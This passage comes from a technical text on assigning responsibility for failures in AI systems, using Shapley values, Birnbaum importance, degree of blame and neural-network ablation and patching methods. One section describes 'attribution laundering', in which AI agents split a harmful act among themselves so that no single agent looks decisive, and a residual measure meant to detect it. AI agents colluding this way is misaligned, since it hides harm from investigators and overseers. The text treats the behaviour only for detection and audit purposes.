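*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists four properties of this division. The shares add up to the total, components that contribute equally get equal shares, a component that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of outcomes are the same weighted sum of the shares for each outcome. Only one division has all four properties. On this request, the monitor V gets nothing because it would have let every possible draft through.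 R makes a difference when M is absent, and if R always succeeds, it contributes exactly as much as M, so each gets half.

The result still depends on what happens when a component is "absent". Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. To find the value of a set of cars, Mu and Najib keep the behaviour of those cars fixed and suppose that the others did whatever made a crash least likely:

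| Which cars brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.2 |
| Only the second | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.12 |

The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The car with the better chance of stopping bears more responsibility. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a 12% risk would have remained even if both cars had braked.

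The same approach changes the result for a mistaken refund. M could best have prevented the refund by refusing, which would also have kept R switched off, so M's share of the responsibility is 1 and R's is 0. R's share is half only if the test compares what happened with what would have happened if M had been removed.

### Birnbaum importance

An engineer deciding what to improve needs to think about future requests. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) gives the standard formula for systems whose components fail independently:

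Importance of i = P(system works if i works) − P(system works if i fails)

This is the probability that the other components are in a state where i determines the result. Suppose the refund assistant "works" if a customer who is entitled to a refund gets one. M approves 95% of such requests, and R would approve 80% of them. The system fails on 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of requests. M's importance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and R's is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so raising M's success rate by one percentage point helps four times as much as raising R's by one point. If R always succeeded, M's importance would be 0, since the customer would get her refund however badly M performed.

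To decide which component to improve first, the engineer should compare how much reliability each repair would add for its cost. M isn't always the better choice, because making either component perfect would remove the same 1% of failures, and R has more room for improvement. *Reliability Importance Metrics* (2021), lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, treats "improvement potential" as a separate measure. It lists other uses for importance measures, such as planning maintenance, stocking spare parts and deciding where to add a backup.

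A shop may not know how reliable its components are. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) explains that Birnbaum also defined structural importance, which depends only on a component's position in the system. M is decisive in only one of R's two possible states, when R fails, so M's structural importance is 1/2. R's is also 1/2, for the same reason.

The assumption that components fail independently is often doubtful for AI systems. For example, if M and R both relied on the same outdated policy page, R would be more likely to fail on requests where M fails. The system would then be less reliable than calculated, and both components would matter more.

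### The synergy residual

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a system for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents. They worry about what they call attribution laundering, in which agents spread a harmful act among themselves so that removing any one of them would have made no difference. To detect it, they compare the harm averted by removing all the agents with the harm averted by removing each one alone:

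ρ = [ A(all) − Σ A(i) ] / A(all)

A(i) is how much the probability of harm falls if one removes agent i and lets the others respond, and A(all) is how much it falls if one removes all the agents. The measure applies only if A(all) is greater than 0.

If the refund was a mistake and R would always have approved it too, removing M and R together averts the harm but removing either alone averts nothing, so the residual is 1. If R would have approved it only 80% of the time, removing M alone averts 0.2 of the harm and the residual is 0.8. If the shop had required both approvals, removing either component would have averted all the harm, and the residual would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. The residual has no lower limit, because each additional required approval lowers it by 1.

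Sardianos and colleagues report the residual alongside the Shapley value because the Shapley value alone can hide an important difference. M and R each get 1/2 whether the shop requires only one approval or both, but the residual is 1 in one case and −1 in the other.

However, a high residual is not evidence of laundering, because an ordinary fallback also produces a residual of 1. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy built for reliability has the same structure. They have not calibrated the measure or studied it on systems where some components are interchangeable and others are essential. For example, suppose M and R both need a lookup service to find the customer's order. Removing that service alone averts all the harm, so the residual for the three components is 0, even though M and R are still perfect substitutes. An investigator would have to calculate the residual for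 M and R separately to detect that they are substitutes.

### Comparing the measures

The table gives the results for four versions of the refund assistant. M approved this request in all of them. The Birnbaum column is also based on the assumption that M approves 95% of all requests from customers entitled to a refund. "Witness counted" refers to the version of the degree of responsibility that Alechina and colleagues use.

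| Arrangement | Actual cause (2015 definition) | Degree, 2004 version | Degree, witness counted | Shapley value | Birnbaum importance | Synergy residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R is on standby and always succeeds | M | M 1, R 0 | M 1/2, R 0 | M 0.5, R 0.5 | M 0, R 0.05 | 1 |
| R is on standby and succeeds 80% of the time | M | M 1, R 0 | M 1/2 or 1, R 0 | M 0.6, R 0.4 | M 0.2, R 0.05 | 0.8 |
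| Both approve, and either is enough | M and R jointly | M 1/2, R 1/2 | M 1/2, R 1/2 | M 0.5, R 0.5 | M 0, R 0.05 | 1 |
| Both approve, and the shop requires both | M and R, each | M 1, R 1 | M 1, R 1 | M 0.5, R 0.5 | M 1, R 0.95 | −1 |

In the second row, M's degree with the witness counted is 1/2 if R would have approved this particular request. If R would not have approved it, the refund depended on M alone and the degree is 1.

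The numbers in the first row are all correct, although they look contradictory. M produced the refund, so someone reconstructing what happened should use the actual-cause verdict and the 2004 degree. R is worth as much as M across the possible combinations of working and missing components, which matters to a shop deciding whether the fallback is worth paying for. Making M more reliable would not get more customers their refunds, which matters to an engineer with a repair budget. The Shapley value, Birnbaum importance and the residual are the same in the first and third rows, so only the actual-cause verdict and the two degrees distinguish a backup that waited from one whose approval also counted.

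An experiment on recommender systems shows that using one measure in place of another can be very misleading. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built systems in which nine retrieval methods each proposed up to 200 items and a ranking model displayed the best ten. In 258,809 cases from three datasets of films and shopping, they asked which components were responsible for an item being included in the list or left out. In one case, the film *Mary Poppins* missed the top ten. One retrieval method had never proposed it, and switching off that method alone changed nothing. But when three other methods were already off, switching it off too raised the film to sixth place, because competing films had lost support. Since three other changes were necessary, the method's degree of responsibility was 1/4.

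Switching off one component at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the component-case pairs in which the component was responsible. When the item had appeared, the component with the highest Shapley value was responsible at least 96% of the time. When the item had been left out and at least one component was responsible, the figure was only 25% to 61%, although Shapley values still correlated strongly with degrees of responsibility overall, at 0.86 to 0.94. The Shapley value averages over every configuration, including those in which the item has already entered the list, whereas the degree of responsibility considers only changes that first keep the item out.

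Li and colleagues' results show that the measures disagree, but not that the degree is right, because they judged responsibility by their own rule. That rule lets an investigator switch off any other components as long as the outcome stays the same. In the refund assistant, an investigator could switch off M, see R approve the refund, and then stop the refund by switching off R. R would get degree 1/2 even though it never actually ran. Because the rule does not hold components at what they actually did, a standby backup gets the same degree as a second approval.

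### Objections to dividing responsibility

The Shapley value's most obvious weakness is that it gives credit to unused components. A supplier whose fallback never ran would rightly object to paying half the cost of a mistaken refund. That objection is decisive against using the Shapley value, with removal as the contrast, to establish what happened on one request. It has much less force against using the value to decide what a component is worth, because customers benefit from having a backup even on days when it doesn't run.

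Shares also depend on how the investigator groups the components. If R consists of two independent fallback services, either of which could replace M, counting them separately gives three perfect substitutes with 1/3 each. M's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the supplier of the fallbacks gets 2/3, although the software is the same. Suppliers would want to split their products when the shop shares out credit and merge them when it shares out losses. Counting the witness creates a similar problem, because M's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas in the 2004 version it would stay at 1.

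Leaving a component out of the audit can also affect the result. In one of Li and colleagues' systems, an allocator decided how many items each retrieval method could contribute. For omitted items, 11% to 14% of the responsible retrieval methods had a smallest set of supporting changes that included the allocator. An audit of the retrieval methods alone would have missed those sets. Li and colleagues require reviewers to list the components, their owners and the permitted changes before the audit begins. This prevents a party from choosing a convenient grouping afterwards, but the original grouping could still be unfair. Reviewers could also repeat the calculation with other reasonable groupings and report how much the shares of responsibility change.

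Another complaint is that degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, and if the shop requires both approvals, M and R each have degree 1. This happens because the degree measures how close each component was to being decisive, and several components can be fully decisive at once. Someone who has to divide a fixed sum, such as a bill, needs shares that add up to the total. They can use the Shapley value, but must then accept its other properties. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several ways of dividing blame and concludes that none is best, because desirable properties conflict. Intuition can't easily settle the choice either, since Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments of multi-agent failures.

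### Degree of blame

All these measures leave out what people knew when they acted. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one:

Degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation × its probability)

Chockler and Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

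Suppose an engineer updates M in the refund assistant, and the new version approves a refund that the old one would have refused. Before the update, she thought there was a 10% chance that the new version had this fault. If it did, installing it would be decisive and her degree of responsibility would be 1. If it did not, her degree would be 0. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.1. If the shop's rules required a test that would have raised her estimate to 60%, her degree of blame is 0.6 when judged by what she should have known. Once she has seen the refund and traced it to the update, her expected degree of responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have judged people by what they knew, what they should have known, or what they knew afterwards.

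Someone can also have a degree of blame without being a cause. The smaller polluter in the river example, which dumped 60 kilograms when 80 was enough to kill the fish, was not a cause under the 2015 definition. Halpern notes that it may still have some blame if it did not know how much the other company had dumped. For example, it might have thought the other company was equally likely to have dumped 50 or 100 kilograms. Its own 60 would have made the difference only in the first case, so its degree of blame is 1/2.

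Chockler and Halpern's definition of degree of blame requires someone with beliefs about what might happen, so it applies more naturally to the engineer, the shop or a human reviewer than to a fallback rule. A reviewer's contribution to an output can be estimated separately, for instance with an entropy-based measure, but her blame also depends on what she could have known. Chockler and Halpern do not offer the degree of blame as a full account of moral blame, since it ignores intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) accounts for how much the person valued each possible outcome as well as how likely she thought it was.

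## Intervening on parts of a neural network

An engineer who has traced a mistaken refund to the learned model M may want to know which part of M produced it. In one way this is easier than testing the whole refund assistant, where nobody can be sure what the human reviewer would have decided. A neural network is a series of equations, and the engineer can rerun them with any internal value changed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) therefore describes neural networks as complete causal graphs. But a network has many parts whose work overlaps, so removing one at a time can mislead here too.

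Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. The network updates it in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Every head and MLP computes an output from the stream and adds it to the stream. If x is the stream before a layer and h₁, h₂ and so on are the layer's heads, then

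z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

Stream after the layer = z + MLP(z)

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a running sum, information can always bypass a component. A "circuit" is a set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's internal value on one input with its value on another and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

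1. Choose a clean input that produces the behaviour, and a corrupted input that differs in the respect of interest, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose a component, such as one attention head or the output of one MLP.
3. Run the model on one input and save the component's value.
4. Run the model on the other input, but overwrite the component with the saved value and let everything later in the network respond.
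5. Measure how far the output has moved, for instance from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for the other components.

The difference between the clean and corrupted inputs determines which components patching can locate. Replacing the clean sentence with its Italian translation would locate the components that represent the language of the text. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would locate those that select which fact to recall. A component that represents only that the answer will be a place has the same value for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so patching between those two inputs cannot find it, even if the model relies on it heavily.

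The output measure also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", because components add to the stream and this difference is close to a linear function of it. Probabilities respond less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. If a measure records only whether the top answer changed, most contributors appear to have no effect, and whichever one happened to cross the threshold appears responsible for the whole change. The logit difference can mislead when a clean value goes into a corrupted run. The corrupted run already favours "Paris", so a change that merely damages the model may lower the logit of "Paris" and look like a recovery of "Rome". Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

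### What to put in a component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution and puts another number in its place. Zero ablation uses 0. It requires no second input, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, recommends it when no contrasting pair is available. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect 0 to be a neutral value for a component. Later components take their input from the same stream, so a value they have never received before can disrupt them even if the ablated component was irrelevant to the task. Mueller makes an exception for units whose usual value is 0, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network.

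Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a set of reference inputs. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that if later components could not receive the actual value, the average would be the best general estimate of it. But the component may never take its average value. Mueller repeats Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a point they never reach.

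Resample ablation replaces a component's value with one it actually takes on another input. When the other input is a matched corrupted one, this is the same as patching, and it preserves whatever the two inputs have in common. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows the effect of this in a small transformer whose program is known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. It belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, because the positions are the same in both inputs. The correct circuit therefore depends on the kind of ablation, even when the program is fully known.

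Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes information about the present input, which is the effect investigators want to measure, but it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's performance least. They tested this on a standard task in which GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". For the median component, the effect under their method was 11% of the effect under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Since their constant also removes all of the component's information about the input, they attribute the whole excess under the other methods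 to spoofing, which would mean that zero ablation exaggerates the importance of a typical component about ninefold.

Models with a known circuit also provide evidence against zero ablation. In the networks of *InterpBench* (2024), zero-ablating components outside the circuit had significant effects, while mean and resample ablation of those components had little or no effect. The comparison is somewhat biased towards resample ablation, because those networks were trained with replacements of that kind.

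Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where zeroing neurons and replacing their values gave very different results. He asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose between two answers to questions about capital cities, and selected 12 neurons for their effect. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because the values barely varied from question to question. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

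A value from a well-matched input is usually the best replacement for explaining a particular output, since the investigator wants to know why the model gave this answer rather than another. Zero ablation is a cruder test of whether the model can do without the component. Li and Janson's constant is useful when the investigator wants to measure how much a component matters over a whole task, or cannot construct a matched input.

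### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and shows which components are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, and two small circuits show why.

Suppose that components A and B feed a third component, C, which alone determines the output. A and B are each 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. In an OR gate, C is 1 if either is 1. In an AND gate, C is 1 only if both are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built both gates in a toy transformer from ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

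OR: C = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B))

AND: C = ReLU(A + B − 1)

They add a third type, the ADDER, in which C is A + B. The table shows what happens to C when an investigator patches A.

| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean run with A corrupted (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run with A clean (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
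| Effect of noising A (clean run minus the same run with A corrupted) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of denoising A (corrupted run with A clean minus corrupted run) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The results for B are the same. Noising one input at a time misses both inputs of the OR gate because the other input is still clean, and denoising one at a time misses both inputs of the AND gate because the other is still corrupted.

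The refund assistant contains an OR gate if the shop pays when either M or R approves, and an AND gate if both must approve. Noising is the but-for test with the corrupted value as the contrast, so it also fails in cases of overdetermination, such as when M and R both approve and either approval would be enough. Denoising M amounts to supposing that R did not approve. The 2001 and 2005 definitions of an actual cause allow this supposition, but the 2015 definition does not.

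In a deep network, denoising also tends to attribute the effects of earlier components to later ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted input consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects everything before it. An investigator can use path patching, which changes a value along only one connection, to see which component feeds which.

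### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two directions differ. Write Y(rest, A) for the output, where "rest" is the information that bypasses component A, and 1 and 0 mean clean and corrupted. Y(1, 1) is the clean run, Y(0, 0) the corrupted run, Y(1, 0) the noising run and Y(0, 1) the denoising run. Then

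Noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

Denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

Adding the last two lines gives the first, so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect because it measures only what passes through the component. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the paths that bypass it.

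For the OR gate, the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The noising effect is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and A seems to do nothing because the interaction cancels its denoising effect. For the AND gate, the denoising effect is 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1. For the ADDER, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so noising and denoising give the same effect.

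Most studies of circuits use noising. To test how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by each effect and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On a grammar task in which the corrupted input changed one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the Mary and John task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names, but 0.509 when it replaced them all with new ones. It was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on a task where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The rankings agreed less in larger models, where the correlation fell to 0.15 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on the year task in GPT-2 XL.

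The size of the interaction depends on three things: how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the rest, and how sharply the later layers curve between the four runs. Formally,

Interaction = δ_Aᵀ H δ_rest

where δ_A and δ_rest are the two changes and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. The interaction vanishes if the component or the rest does not change, or if the later layers simply add the two contributions together. That explains the high correlations for inputs that differ by a word.

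Nearly identical inputs are not always the best choice. When the corrupted sentence only swaps Mary and John, one name still occurs twice, so the components that detect repetition contribute little to the difference between the runs. Noising then leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repetition, out of the top 26. When the corrupted sentence uses entirely new names and repeats none, one of those heads ranks second. Noising and denoising can therefore agree because the contrast failed to test part of the mechanism.

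Agreement on benchmarks may be just as uninformative. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these compiled programs and found that the interaction was negligible throughout 99 of them. A method that uses only noising could therefore do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

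Three heads of GPT-2 small show how the terms combine on the name task. The numbers are average changes in the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Head | Work it does | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
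| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes against the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Either ranking alone would be misleading. Noising hides most of the effect of the head that contributes most to the answer, and denoising almost entirely misses a head whose output matters only when other heads use it. The sign of the interaction does not identify the kind of gate. It is positive for both the layer 5 head and the layer 10 head, but the layer 10 head has a harmful effect that other heads partly offset, which is neither an AND nor an OR.

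These averages come from 1,000 pairs of sentences and can be a poor guide to any one pair. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the denoising effect varied between sentences by more than its average size. Someone who wants to explain a single output should therefore patch on the input that produced it and not rely on a head's average effect.

Patching several components at once adds further interactions. In the year task, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. Dividing the excess by 1.107 gives about 0.2 for the synergy residual that Sardianos and colleagues use for groups of agents. Ablating more components can also have a smaller effect. In the name task, ablating the 26 heads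 of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the heads outside the circuit shift the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone.

### Mueller's two objections

Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability researchers had adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without considering its known problems. One problem is overdetermination: if two neurons each raise a third almost to its maximum, a search that removes one component at a time will miss both. Mueller notes that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make these omissions systematic and therefore harder to accept, even in a large network. Another difficulty is that effects in a network are matters of degree, and researchers usually discard those below a chosen threshold.

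The other problem is that dependence does not always pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he did not survive because of the boulder, since he would have lived without it.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that A causes C when A causes B and B causes C: A can bring about every value that B can take, and every route from A to C passes through B. Single heads and neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components also influence B and the residual stream carries information around it. Arrows from one head to a second, and from the second to the output, therefore do not show that the output depends on the first head.

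Keeping only the components that change the output when ablated leaves gaps in the explanation. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, found a feature that continues numbered lists, but the circuit it reported contained nothing that fed this feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself instead of the model's output, and found a sequence of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. He recommends keeping some links of this kind and treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects.

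To deal with redundancy, he recommends patching in both directions, using more varied inputs, and intervening on combinations of components. Researchers had already found preemption in language models, in the form of backup heads that take over when others are ablated. But he acknowledges that nobody had yet shown a large language model in which several active components were each fully sufficient for the same effect. The effects of components usually add together, and in that case ablating one component at a time can detect each one's contribution.

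Later evidence mostly supports this caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats overdetermination as the main obstacle for causal methods, but it uses the term to include backups. The two early MLPs in the year task only partly overlap, since ablating either one alone had a clear effect.

Yavuz's second experiment found redundancy in the ways of changing a model's answer, but it does not supply the missing example of an overdetermined answer. He asked three models questions that require two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. He then patched in the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the film's main character, and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Across the three models, patching all 12 changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no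 neuron in common each did so alone. A group of neurons found by patching therefore need not be the only one that can change an answer. Although either subset could produce "Simba", the original answer "Scar" depended on both, as in an AND gate, because corrupting either was enough to lose it.

### Recovering the gates

Chen and colleagues classify connections by searching for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and comparing the results. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. This avoids testing every combination of components.

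This analysis also explains the errors of existing methods, most of which use noising. ACDC, an automated search, removes connections one at a time and leaves out those that seem unimportant. At an OR gate with inputs A and B, it discards A, which makes B indispensable, so it keeps B. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the search order. EAP, a faster method, misses both inputs because it uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others remain intact.

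Chen and colleagues checked the classification on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection from a supposed OR gate did little damage. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDERs the second removal added considerably to the damage. OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. On this and two other tasks, the combined search found circuits that varied less from run to run than circuits of equal size found by noising, and removing the combined search's circuits hurt the model's performance more.

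However, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the ordinary ones when run on their own, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit is largely theoretical. This is expected, since one input is enough to keep an OR gate working. The classification also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If denoising keeps too few, some ADDERs look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues make the two circuits equal in size to limit this error, but nothing in the network requires this. A head that works against the right answer also doesn't fit naturally into any of the three types. Even so, *CLUE* (2025) has used the scheme to make models forget selected information, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has used it to study further training.

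Arbitrary choices between redundant connections can also look like real differences in how a model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. But connections from one circuit also helped with the other kinds of token, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper suggests repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This gives a more stable circuit, but it can remove redundant causes. If each run keeps one of three interchangeable connections at random, none of the three will appear in most runs.

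## Finding backup components inside a neural network

Researchers first found backup heads in a language model while checking whether they had missed anything. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, were working out how GPT-2 small performs the name task, in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit they found works in three stages:

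1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Four heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more heads make the model less likely to output whichever name the name movers copy. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

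They then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the damaged model, they found other heads writing the right name to the output and labelled the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and the other two had favoured "John".

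A simpler circuit without the backups reproduced the intact model's performance about as well as the full circuit did, so comparing performance could not show whether components were missing. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which the circuit and the whole model should respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This suggests that even with eight backups, the circuit left out much of what the model could use to compensate for missing heads.

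### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that backups can form without dropout. It tested a 7-billion-parameter language model, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

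McGrath and colleagues compared two quantities for each layer of a language model. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer, replacing its output with values from other prompts, and lets later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation should also disrupt any later layers that use the output. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of what ablation had removed from the logit.

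It is unclear why a network would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would encourage robustness much as dropout does.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They measured

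Self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested several model families, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and found that the models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the network overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head raised the logit of the right token. A head's average self-repair is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular output.

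### What explains self-repair

Part of the effect is arithmetic. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a normalization step divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

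Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, not −0.5. The drop is more than a third smaller than the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they say it explains up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different fraction. They advise treating the figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. The choice of ablation also affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under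 zero ablation.

Another part of the repair comes from components that stop opposing the ablated one. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit then falls by only 0.3, so other components appear to have made up for most of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair in this way, although they differ from prompt to prompt. The two heads that lower the right name's logit in Wang and colleagues' circuit can have a similar effect by lowering it less.

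*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair largely reflects components that already counteract others in the intact model. Such opposition seems to be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes supplied part of it, especially early in the network. But they did not find systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so this effect cannot explain the backups in the name circuit.

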